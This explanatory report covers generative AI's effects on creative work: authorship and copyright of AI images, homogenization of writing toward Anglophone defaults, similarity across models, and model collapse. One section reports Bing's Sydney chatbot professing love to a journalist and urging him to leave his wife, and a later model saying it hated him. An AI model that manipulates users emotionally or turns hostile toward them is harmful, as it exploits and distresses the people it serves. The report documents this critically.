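AI could also weaken skill among people who still have work. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with professional illustrators. With AI assistance, their pictures improved quickly at first, but further effort then improved them much less. A significant number stopped early, accepting a worse final picture to save time. Beginners who make the same choice may practise less, though the experiment did not test beginners.

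Human creators could keep their income if enough people were willing to pay more for their work. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 69 percent of respondents thought that fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods. According to Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026), 43 percent of streaming users would skip a fully AI-generated track without listening. Yet 61 percent said they would listen at least once out of curiosity, and many already have AI songs in their libraries without knowing it. Lanternier says that people replay AI songs they like as they would any other song, but feel much less attached to the artists behind them. If so, human musicians may keep an advantage in selling concert tickets and T-shirts, which depend more on attachment than streams do.

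For books, quality alone may not protect human authors. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports that readers preferred those outputs to the work of expert human writers. When AI novels carry no label, sales figures cannot show what buyers would pay for human work. But at least one large publisher thought the difference mattered. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention that Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after outside analysts concluded that AI had written most of it. Researchers could test what readers would pay by offering them similar books at different prices, with accurate labels, and recording which they bought.

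The final step, a shortage of new human work for training AI systems, depends on more than creators' income. Many people write songs and stories for no money and may continue to do so. Work that takes years of full-time practice, such as literary translation or orchestral composition, is most at risk because few people can afford to learn it without being paid while they learn.

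## How people create with AI, and who counts as the author

A detector can estimate how much of a novel came from a model, but not what the writer did. She may have typed one sentence and published the result, or spent months rejecting and rewriting drafts. The difference affects both what people make and whether they can claim authorship.

### From a prompt to a finished picture

In 2022 Jason Allen, who ran a tabletop games company, won a first prize at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture he made mostly with the image generator Midjourney. He used more than 600 prompts, or written descriptions of what he wanted, according to *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* (Brooks, 2026).

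Midjourney starts each picture from different random noise, so the same prompt leads to different pictures. It normally produces four at a time, so 600 prompts could give about 2,400. Users can pick one and ask for variations, or rewrite the prompt. They can also erase part of a picture and let the model fill the gap, combine pieces of several pictures, or paint over them by hand. Mondaq's *Copyrighting AI And Art* (2026) notes that Allen refined his picture in Photoshop, an image editor. Songwriters can work in a similar way with a music generator, for example by keeping the chorus from one take and generating new verses.

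The table compares Allen's picture with one that somebody might make from a single prompt, "an opera in space".

| Decision | Single prompt | Allen's picture |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Person | Person |
| Composition | Model | Model proposed, Allen chose and steered |
| Faces, robes and light | Model | Mostly the model, with Allen's edits |
| Which candidate to keep | Person, from four | Allen, from a great many |
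| When to stop | Person, within a minute | Allen, after weeks |

The number of prompts a person writes is only a rough guide to their influence on the result. Someone could write 600 prompts to get closer to a picture she has in mind, or she could write as many simply by trying again until something appeals to her.

### Better stories that resemble each other

The best-known experiment on writing with AI is in *Generative artificial intelligence enhances creativity but reduces the diversity of novel content* (2023; journal version 2024). Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. A third worked alone, and the others could ask GPT-4 for either one opening idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers could use AI.

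When writers had up to five AI-generated ideas available, their stories scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9 percent higher for usefulness, which covered whether a story was appropriate, feasible and publishable. Writers who scored low on a creativity test gained the most, while high scorers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar the stories were by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Stories by people with access to AI were closer to the AI's ideas. They were also closer to each other, but by less than one point on a 100-point scale.

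Later studies mostly agree. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. AI assistance raised creativity by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. It lowered the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, but this figure is much less certain because it rests on only six estimates.

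### Which part of the work to give to AI

How much diversity is lost depends on what the AI does. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors and explain them. The metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them, but not measurably so when people invented them and AI only helped with the explanations. Without AI, non-native speakers produced a more varied set than native speakers, but this advantage was no longer detectable when AI supplied the ideas.

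Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided story writing into planning, drafting and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo did each step. Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones (5.10 out of 7, compared with 4.35), but the all-AI stories were less diverse (0.19, compared with 0.53). The researchers then gave people one role and left the rest to AI. The diversity of the final stories was 0.40 when people revised, 0.36 when they planned, 0.28 when they wrote the draft and 0.21 when they only reviewed.

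Revisers added variety because they often dropped or changed parts of the plot, whereas the AI mostly reworded and elaborated. But the revisers' stories had the lowest average creativity rating, 4.54. Planning looks like the better compromise between variety and creativity, though the differences in creativity between roles were not statistically significant, with only 20 to 30 stories per arrangement.

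Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion to Dong and Yakura. Using a newer model, they found more diversity when AI supplied ideas and people wrote the text than when people supplied ideas and AI wrote. For scientific hypotheses, people writing from AI ideas even produced more diversity than people working alone.

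Much of the conflict probably comes from what the researchers measured. Nguyen and colleagues compared whole texts, including the AI's wording, while Dong and Yakura's main result covered only the metaphors. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations, the AI-polished texts also became more alike. AI can therefore make wording converge when it polishes texts, and ideas converge in the other arrangement. People in Nguyen and colleagues' study could also keep asking for new ideas, which may have helped them avoid the most common ones.

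Nguyen and colleagues also worked out how diversity changes as more people use AI. Let x be the share of people who use it. Choose two works at random, and the average difference between them is:

diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × B

As more people create with AI, a society could lose little variety at first and much more later. Suppose the average difference between two works is 0.6 when both are made without AI, 0.3 when both are made with it, and 0.65 when only one is. If half the people use AI, the average difference across all works falls only from 0.6 to 0.55, because AI-assisted works still differ from the others. If everyone uses it, the average falls to 0.3.

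Most arrangements lost less diversity when people worked with a mixture of five models and many personas instead of a single model. In some arrangements, diversity was highest when only part of the group used AI. However, the researchers simulated the share of people using AI by mixing finished works. People who can choose freely among models might also all pick the same popular one.

### Skill and the sense of ownership

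AI assistance can improve a work without improving the person's skill. In experiments by Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2025), AI helped people with creative tasks while they had it, but some did worse on their own afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yiyong Zhou and others, in which people's work remained more alike after they lost access to AI. These findings don't show how years of use affect a painter or novelist.

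The evidence on ownership is mixed. In Li and colleagues' study, people felt they had contributed about as much in a mostly AI chain as in an all-human one. But each person did only one of the six steps, so even the all-human stories were not fully theirs. A study of 266 people that Holzner and colleagues reviewed found that AI improved people's creative writing but made the experience worse.

Readers are stricter about authorship. Doshi and Hauser told evaluators which writers had access to AI and showed them the ideas it had supplied. The evaluators gave writers with access to one AI idea 25 percent less ownership of their stories than writers who had worked alone, and those with access to five ideas 31 percent less.

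### Four views of authorship

On one view, the author is whoever controls the expression, meaning the particular words, sounds or shapes. The person who typed "an opera in space" chose an idea, but the model determined almost everything visible. Allen controlled his Photoshop edits and perhaps some features he could reliably get by changing the prompt.

Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and cites *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde. The Supreme Court upheld the photographer's copyright because he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume, draperies and light. Allen had less direct control, so he is closer to a street photographer, who controls little besides where to stand and when to press the button. But a street photographer can see the scene before taking the picture, whereas Allen saw each image only after Midjourney had made it.

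Others think selection can make someone an author. Collage artists use pictures that other people took, and film directors choose between takes that actors performed. On this view, Allen has a stronger claim to authorship than someone who picked one of four candidates, because he rejected many. The judges at the fair also chose his picture over many others, and nobody considers them its authors. But unlike their choices, Allen's influenced the next candidates, much as a director's comments influence the next take.

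A third view holds that the author is the person who means to make the work, presents it as their own and takes responsibility for it. A model cannot be held responsible for a libellous picture, but Allen can, and so can anyone who publishes the result of a single prompt. This rule is good for deciding whom to blame but less useful for deciding whom to praise, because a publisher may be held responsible for a book that somebody else wrote.

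The fourth view spreads authorship across the user, the model's developers and the people whose works trained the model. Allen would get a larger share than the single-prompt user, but the rest is hard to divide because nobody can reliably trace a painted robe to particular training pictures. Many people accept part of this view. In Doshi and Hauser's study, 52 percent of evaluators agreed that creators should be compensated when an AI's output is based on their work, and 32 percent disagreed.

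The views that base authorship on control or selection best explain why weeks of revision might matter, because a person can exercise more or less of either. Courts and copyright officials also use these two views the most.

### Copyright in AI outputs

In the United States, a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image with his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025 because it read the Copyright Act as requiring human authorship, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his case in March 2026. Since Thaler claimed no human contribution, the judges did not have to decide how much human contribution is enough.

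The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone do not make a user the author of AI output, because they work as instructions and users cannot predict or control what the model does with them. People can still own their edits or a creative arrangement of AI material. For example, the Office protected the story and layout of a comic book but not its AI images, according to PC Gamer's *AI-generated images still can't be copyrighted*. In 2025 the Office registered an AI image by the creator of the image tool Invoke, who had repeatedly selected areas of the picture and had the model redo them.

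The Office refused to register Allen's picture as a whole, though it said he could have registered his own edits. He sued in 2024. Myers (2026) reported in *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* that the court had still not decided the case in November 2026. In May 2026 Ankit Sahni sued over another refusal. He had given an AI program his own photograph of a sunset and told it to imitate Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. His case may be stronger than Allen's because the composition began with his photograph.

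European Union law protects a work if it is the author's own intellectual creation, and courts look for free and creative choices to decide whether it is. The Decoder's *Supreme Court AI copyright decision sounds sweeping but actually settles very little* describes a recent Munich ruling that denied protection to AI images because they were too generic and nobody had reworked them. The judge accepted that work made with substantial human input could qualify. National courts will have to decide what counts as substantial until the EU's Court of Justice rules on it.

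Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI images. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court upheld a man's copyright in a portrait he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judges reasoned that he had chosen and ordered the prompts, and had set and adjusted the parameters until the picture matched his intentions. A court in Zhangjiagang later rejected a claim over images of butterfly-shaped chairs because the designer could not show enough creative input. Allen would probably have a better chance under the Beijing court's reasoning than with the US Copyright Office, particularly if he had kept records of his prompts.

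The United Kingdom has an unusual rule for works with no human author. Under section 9(3) of its 1988 copyright act, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the necessary arrangements. This is usually the person who entered the prompt, according to RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI*. A picture made from a single prompt might therefore have copyright in Britain but not in America. This is uncertain, because a work must also be original, and courts usually judge originality by a human author's creative choices. In March 2026 the government said it would prefer to remove the rule but postponed the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026).

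### What people think once they know

People often value a work less when they believe AI made it. Raj, Berg and Seamans first reported no meaningful effect in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023). *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports their 16 later experiments, with 27,491 participants. Readers rated the same writing 6.2 percent lower on average when they believed AI had written it, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Ratings also fell when readers thought a person had written with help from AI. The work seemed less authentic to them, and presenting the AI as more human or as a collaborator did not reliably change this.

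Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for crediting a story to an AI. Each of the 254 participants read one of two very short stories by Claude, a language model. Some saw a human author's name, some saw Claude's and the rest saw none. Average ratings were 4.72 out of 7 with the human name and 4.52 with Claude's. This gap of about 4 percent is close to the larger project's result. The two findings are compatible, because the study was too small to reliably detect an effect of that size.

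The label had a much larger effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They guessed that the human author had spent about 148 minutes on it and that Claude had spent six. People who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more, though they may have assumed that a story they liked had taken longer.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for beauty and meaning when they were labelled "AI-generated". It also cites evidence that people distrust AI text mainly when they know human and AI work are mixed, as they are in most online shops. If so, human authors may also lose some trust when readers cannot tell which books people wrote.

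These penalties give artists a reason to keep quiet about using AI, although audiences object to that as well. In Doshi and Hauser's study, 70 percent of evaluators objected to using AI for a story without acknowledging it, while only 36 percent thought using AI for stories was unethical. It is hard to know how many artists hide their use of AI, because they have reason to hide it from researchers too. The self-published novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample suggest that undisclosed use is common in at least one market.

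Some artists have revealed their use of AI only after winning a prize. In 2023 the German photographer Boris Eldagsen turned down a Sony World Photography Award, explaining that he had entered an image made with AI to test whether competitions were ready for such work. Judges may miss the use of AI even when an entry is labelled. Allen had entered his picture as "Jason M. Allen via Midjourney", but two of the judges later said they had not known Midjourney was an AI program, though they would have given him the prize anyway.

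## How the habits of dominant models affect minority cultures

People who ask a model for help with writing rarely specify everything. If a prompt doesn't say where a wedding takes place or how formal a letter should be, the model usually picks whatever was most common in its training data. These defaults suit some users better than others. If many people accept them, groups' writing styles may become more alike, which researchers call homogenization.

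### Where a default comes from

Training data is the first source of these habits. About 93 percent of the words used to train GPT-3, the 2020 model from which the first ChatGPT descended, were English. Within English, the American variety has an advantage, according to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026). Most models wrote American English when asked just for English, and they sometimes still did when asked for British English.

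Human ratings are the second source. To train InstructGPT, ChatGPT's direct predecessor, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, so a small group's idea of a good answer shaped a product used worldwide.

The third source is decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into words. Suppose a model has to continue "My favourite festival is" and assigns these probabilities:

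| Festival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Christmas | 50% |
| Thanksgiving | 20% |
| Diwali | 15% |
| Eid | 8% |
| Lunar New Year | 4% |
| Onam, a harvest festival in Kerala | 3% |

An autocomplete tool that always shows the most likely continuation will suggest Christmas every time. A common alternative, top-p sampling, picks at random from the shortest list of most likely options whose probabilities add up to at least a set total, often 90 percent. Here the first four festivals add up to 93 percent, so the model would never mention Onam.

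How much each source contributes is not settled. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) found that models' answers were already very similar after the first stage of tuning, in which a model learns to follow instructions, and before any training on ratings. The researchers then tried to teach a model unusual metaphors, such as time as a sandwich. After one example, the model still compared time to a river. Its habit changed only after five to seven copies of the sandwich example. This suggests that the preference for rivers came from the original training data, and that a slightly more varied set of tuning examples would not remove it.

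Tests with current or recent models mostly find an American or Anglophone default. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 answered survey questions without being told to represent any country. Both models' answers were closer to those of Americans than to those of people in Japan, Iran, India, France or China. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports that three models followed Anglophone norms more reliably than other norms when prompts did not spell out the local norm. The gap was 22 to 26 percentage points in free writing and 11 points or less in multiple-choice questions. The models could therefore often recognize what people elsewhere do but did not write it unprompted.

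*Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) found that when no culture was named, a model's metaphors for time were closer to its "American" metaphors than to its Indian or Brazilian ones, but the results for other concepts did not consistently favour one culture.

### Indian writers with an American autocomplete

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) ran the best-known experiment on how defaults affect users, reported in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for leave. About half wrote without AI suggestions. The others could press one key to accept short suggestions from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

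The AI always suggested Christmas as the first festival and pizza or sushi as the first food. With its suggestions, Indian and American essays became more alike, and their similarity score rose from 0.48 to 0.54 out of 1. Using AI moved Indians' writing towards the way Americans wrote without it more than it moved Americans' writing towards the way Indians wrote without it. A program that guessed each writer's country was right for 90.6 percent of essays written without AI and 83.5 percent of those written with it. For the emails, which had no festivals or foods to reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent.

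In an essay about Diwali, an Indian participant writing without AI described earthen lamps, the worship of the goddess Laxmi and the honouring of cows. Another, who used AI, wrote about lights, sweets, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday.

AI suggestions saved Indians and Americans similar amounts of time, 35 and 30 percent respectively. But Indians accepted more suggestions, and about 53 percent of their text came from the AI, compared with 42 percent for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted. They also report that Indians edited suggestions more often, but the difference was small (63.5 percent of tasks, compared with 59.4 percent), and the statistical test counted repeated samples of the same data as new evidence.

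The similarity results also look more certain than they are, because the researchers compared thousands of pairs of essays by only 118 people. The evidence that the suggestions changed what people chose is even weaker. Three Indian participants who had AI suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, and none of those without suggestions did, but Christmas was about equally common in both groups. The change in style is better supported, because the researchers found it using two different methods.

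### Emails in Japanese and English

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, a September 2026 experiment by Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, used newer models and let people write in their own languages. In it, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three difficult emails to a boss, for example to refuse a task. They wrote the first alone. For each of the other two, they could edit an AI draft, which was direct for one email and full of apologies and polite hedges for the other. The researchers counted polite and indirect phrases per 100 words.

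Without AI, Japanese emails contained more of them. Direct drafts lowered the Japanese count by 3.7, while polite drafts barely changed it. Polite drafts raised the American count by 4.9, while direct drafts lowered it by only 0.5. The influence can therefore run toward the West as well as from it.

Much of this pattern follows from how much of the draft people kept. On average, 87 to 95 percent of the words in their final emails came from the draft, so an email ended up close to the draft's style whoever sent it. Someone who already writes politely therefore shifts more when given a blunt draft. The important finding is that people kept so much of a draft that did not sound like them.

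The experiment probably overstates the effect in ordinary offices. Sakai and colleagues chose the most and least polite drafts that three models had produced. The models wrote more politely when prompted in Japanese than in English, so a Japanese employee would usually get a more suitable draft. The analysis also left out the 36 percent of American participants and 3 percent of Japanese participants who did not request both drafts. Some of the Americans who declined said they wanted to sound genuine. Nobody tested whether participants wrote differently afterwards without AI.

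### Are all models alike?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argued in *Artificial Hivemind* that switching to another model would do little to help people escape one model's defaults, because models have similar habits. They asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time and plotted the answers on a two-dimensional map, where the answers formed two main clusters. In the larger cluster, time was a river, and in the smaller it was a weaver.

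One study measured the similarity of models' answers to 100 open-ended requests by comparing the answers' embeddings. A score near 0 means that two texts have almost nothing in common, and a score of 1 means that their embeddings point in the same direction. When answering the same request, a single model's answers usually averaged above 0.8, while answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82.

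*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and used a language model to label what each answer compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many rarer images made up the rest. In answers from 43 of the original study's models, a river appeared 90.2 percent of the time. The two clusters therefore described the answers poorly, but the correction makes the models look more uniform.

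Their stronger criticism concerns the baseline, the score that counts as normal. Jiang and colleagues gave scores for answers to unrelated requests, such as a metaphor for time and an advertisement for a phone case. These score about 0.1, which makes 0.8 look unusually high. But two people answering the same question in the same language will use some of the same words. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8.

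Some of the effect remains. Even with a setting meant to increase variety, 61 percent of the original study's pairs of answers scored above 0.8 for similarity, two to three times the share among pairs that expressed different ideas. One version of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of the criticism. It describes the clusters as regions that stand out in the plot and says the unrelated pairs are not a "matched baseline".

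The right baseline would be human answers, because "time is a river" is an ancient comparison and people might choose it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online but gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with human answers from a collection published in 2023. The human set has about three answers, each by a different volunteer, to each of 390 prompts in 13 languages. Average similarity was 0.66 between different people's answers, 0.75 between different models' answers, and 0.86 between repeated answers from one model. Switching models therefore adds some variety, but less than asking another person.

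The models' answers were four times as long as people's, which could inflate their similarity. Cutting all answers to 500 characters left the gap in similarity between one model's answers and several people's almost unchanged, but the researchers did not repeat this check for answers from different models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites work by Wenger and Kenett, who also found models' answers to creativity tests more alike than people's, even after allowing for how the answers were structured. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), models' ratings of emotions had an average correlation of 0.72 with each other and 0.47 with people's.

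Texts can be more alike even when each contains more ideas. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI-written answers to a survey question about drones typically mentioned four themes, while human answers mentioned one. The AI answers still resembled each other more, as did the AI-assisted stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

### Small languages, images and music

Davey and colleagues found that models gave less varied answers than people, but that the gap was smallest in Basque, the only language in their study with little training text. The better a model translated into a language, the more uniform its answers in that language tended to be. Some small models seemed varied only because their Basque was incoherent, but the pattern held when the researchers excluded cases where models often failed to write in the right language. If greater skill in a language causes the uniformity, improving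 a model's Basque would make it more useful to Basque speakers but also more repetitive. One language is too little evidence to say whether this applies to small languages in general.

In 2024 Brian Thompson and colleagues found that machine translations made up a large share of the web text in languages with little digital text. A model that learns such a language from the web may partly learn the habits of translation software.

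Many image generators use a second program to rewrite a user's short prompt into a longer one before drawing anything. This program can add its own defaults to those of the image generator. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) examined this step in three models and found that it treated the United States as the most ordinary setting, followed by the United Kingdom. Nordic and Middle Eastern settings were among the most distinctive. Because the Nordic countries are also Western, "Anglophone" describes this default better than "Western".

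AI-generated images can look foreign even when the prompt is only "a house". Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023) asked 540 people in 27 countries how well images of everyday things reflected their surroundings. The images matched the United States best, followed by India, and other countries usually scored below 3 out of 5. Adding a country's name to the prompt raised the score by 1.44 points for DALL·E 2, which is now out of date.

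Most of the evidence on music is about training data. Mehta and colleagues (2025) found that non-Western genres made up 5.7 percent of the hours in the datasets researchers use to train music generators. Companies may train their generators on other data. A shortage of recordings can make a generator play Turkish makam badly, but there is much less research on how this affects the music people make or hear.

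### Do people pick up the machine's words?

AI could also affect how people write and speak when they aren't using it. To show this, researchers have to separate AI's influence from ordinary changes in language.

One way to detect AI's influence on writing is to predict a word's frequency from its earlier trend and look for a sudden departure. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) did this with 15 million biomedical abstracts. The words that became unexpectedly common during the pandemic were mostly about the pandemic itself, such as "coronavirus", while those in 2024 were mostly stylistic, such as "delves". A new disease or discovery wouldn't explain a change in style, so AI is the most likely explanation. Kobak and colleagues estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of that year's abstracts. This shows that scientists used AI to write, but not that they had adopted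 its vocabulary themselves.

Speech is a better test than writing, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into a conversation. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts and found an abrupt rise in words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve" and "meticulous". Speakers may have read from AI-written notes, particularly in talks, or learned the words from other people. The experiment that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite avoids these problems, but it tested brief exposure to a chatbot's words, and the effects may not last.

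For minority cultures, losing the traces of a first language may matter more than the spread of a few fashionable words. Korean and German researchers writing in English often choose different constructions because of their native languages. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that these traces have weakened in research abstracts since language models came into use. When a model rewrote every abstract, the traces weakened by more than this observed decline. The rewriting test gives an upper limit on AI's effect on published abstracts, since many authors use it for only a few sentences or not at all. Some researchers may also welcome the change, because reviewers can no longer identify them as foreign.

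### What might help

The easiest remedy is to tell the model which culture to use. The table, from *The American Ghost in the Machine*, shows the distance between a model's survey answers and those of each country. Lower numbers mean the answers are closer.

| Country | GPT-5, no country named | GPT-5, told the country | DeepSeek V3.1, no country named | DeepSeek V3.1, told the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
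| Japan | 255 | 253 | 252 | 98 |
| Iran | 202 | 203 | 154 | 126 |
| India | 187 | 128 | 168 | 81 |
| France | 205 | 159 | 153 | 209 |
| China | 237 | 181 | 258 | 180 |

Naming the country usually helped, but it did not improve GPT-5's answers for Japan or Iran, and it made DeepSeek's answers less French. When told to answer for Iran, GPT-5 gave answers much closer to China's (84). A user who doesn't know the culture could not tell that the answers misrepresented it. *The Culture Within* adds that models rarely hedged when a prompt stated a false norm, so people outside the Anglophone world have to explain more to the model and risk more if they make a mistake.

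Prompting can also increase variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea's share of classifiable metaphors fell from 48 to about 35 percent. But more answers could not be classified, the number of distinct ideas did not measurably rise, and the researchers did not check whether the metaphors were good.

A tool could also warn its users about its AI's values. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI's suggestions when they were told about its values. Relying less on the AI protects a writer's own style but gives up some of the help.

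Local models go further because their builders choose the data. Researchers in the Basque Country built Latxa, released in 2024, by training Meta's Llama 2 further on 4.3 million Basque documents. It matched GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, in Basque language proficiency but did worse in reading comprehension and general knowledge. NileChat (2025), a small model for Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, outperformed other Arabic models of its size. Mehta and colleagues had more mixed results when they used small datasets to adapt two music generators to Hindustani classical music and Turkish makam.

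Having a local developer does not guarantee that a model reflects the local culture. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, but when no country was named, its model's answers were about five times as far from China's as from America's. Local models also have to compete with the assistants already built into email programs and phones, whose defaults most people never change.

Communities may also want to control the data itself, including who can profit from it. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading Māori sentences. About 2,500 people signed up and provided more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. The broadcaster used the recordings to build speech recognition and wrote a licence that limits their use to projects that benefit Māori. The trust this earned probably helped attract volunteers. But a licence covers only the recordings a community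 holds. OpenAI trained its speech recognition system Whisper on web audio that included more than a thousand hours of Māori, without asking Te Hiku Media or anyone else who could represent its speakers.

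## How AI systems pass culture to one another, and how people write for AI readers

AI systems take in material made by people, such as the recordings from which Whisper learned Māori, and increasingly material made by other AI systems. This AI-made material can reach them in three ways. Developers may include it in the training data of a later model, which changes how that model behaves for every user. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, may read each other's messages. A chatbot may also find an AI-written page while searching the web for an answer, a step called retrieval. Messages and retrieved pages do not change the model, so their influence ends with the task unless a person or an agent saves the text where others will find it.

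### Sydney and the training route

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot called itself Sydney, its internal code name, told the *New York Times* journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him, and urged him to leave his wife. Roose published the transcript, news outlets around the world wrote about it, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The articles stayed on the web, where AI companies collect training data. In 2024 Roose reported that several newer chatbots were critical of him, including Meta's Llama 3, which ended a long complaint with "I hate Kevin Roose".

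The persona had apparently passed from a chatbot to journalists and then to later models, with people picking out the most alarming lines along the way. Nobody outside Meta can trace Llama's answer to particular articles, and some of the other chatbots could have found the story by searching. But experiments make the path plausible. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. A model told that it was Pangolin could reply in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. This worked only if the training data described Pangolin in many different wordings, and heavy news coverage provides the same kind of variety.

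In a clearer case, Anthropic found in 2025 that an early version of its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes behaved like the AI in an earlier Anthropic experiment and mentioned a fictional company from it. The model's training data included transcripts of that experiment that researchers had published.

Traits can also pass through text that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists, and it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so this route reaches far fewer models than news coverage does.

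### Model collapse

If each generation of models trains only on the output of the last, rare material tends to disappear first. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. Suppose a model learns from 100 songs, one of them a sea shanty, and writes 100 new songs, each with a 1 percent chance of being a shanty. The chance that none of them is a shanty is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. In that case, a model trained only on the new songs has no shanties to learn from, and neither do its successors. If the developers keep the original songs in the training data, every later model still has a shanty to learn from.

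Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each fresh copy on the output of the one before. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But quality declined much less when each generation also trained on a tenth of the original articles.

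Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of using model output. Developers can replace the old data with it, or add it to everything they have collected so far. Let e be the error of the first model, which learns from human data alone. In a simple statistical setting, the errors after n generations are:

replacing: n × e

adding: at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × e

After ten generations, replacing the collection gives an error of 10e. Adding to it gives an error of at most about 1.55e, which never exceeds 1.65e however many generations follow. Each model still makes new mistakes, but they make up a shrinking share of the collection.

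Researchers still disagree about how far this solves the problem. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable without real data and accumulation as a way to mitigate it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who think accumulation only delays collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. Yet *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, argues that keeping even 1 percent real data changes the outcome.

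Part of the dispute is over the meaning of "collapse". Shumailov and colleagues used it for a decline that continues from one generation to the next. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for any model that does significantly worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. A model whose error levels off too high has collapsed by this second definition, but not by Shumailov's. A little real data may therefore prevent a continuing decline even if a little synthetic data prevents further improvement.

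Companies keep their old archives, so real training is closer to adding new data than to replacing old data. They also use synthetic data deliberately, for example by keeping only mathematical solutions that a program has checked. But *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the known remedies assume that the developer controls the process, knows which model wrote the text or has reliable labels. Developers have none of these for much of the web, where Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of pages contain AI text. A gradual loss of rare forms therefore seems more likely than a sudden breakdown. It would also be harder to notice, because a dialect or a type of ballad contributes very little to a model's average error.

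### The telephone game

Repeated rewriting can change a text in a consistent direction even if nobody retrains the model. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a model a human-written text and told it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then gave the result to another copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued this way for 50 steps. They ran 1,800 of these chains, using six models and 20 starting texts.

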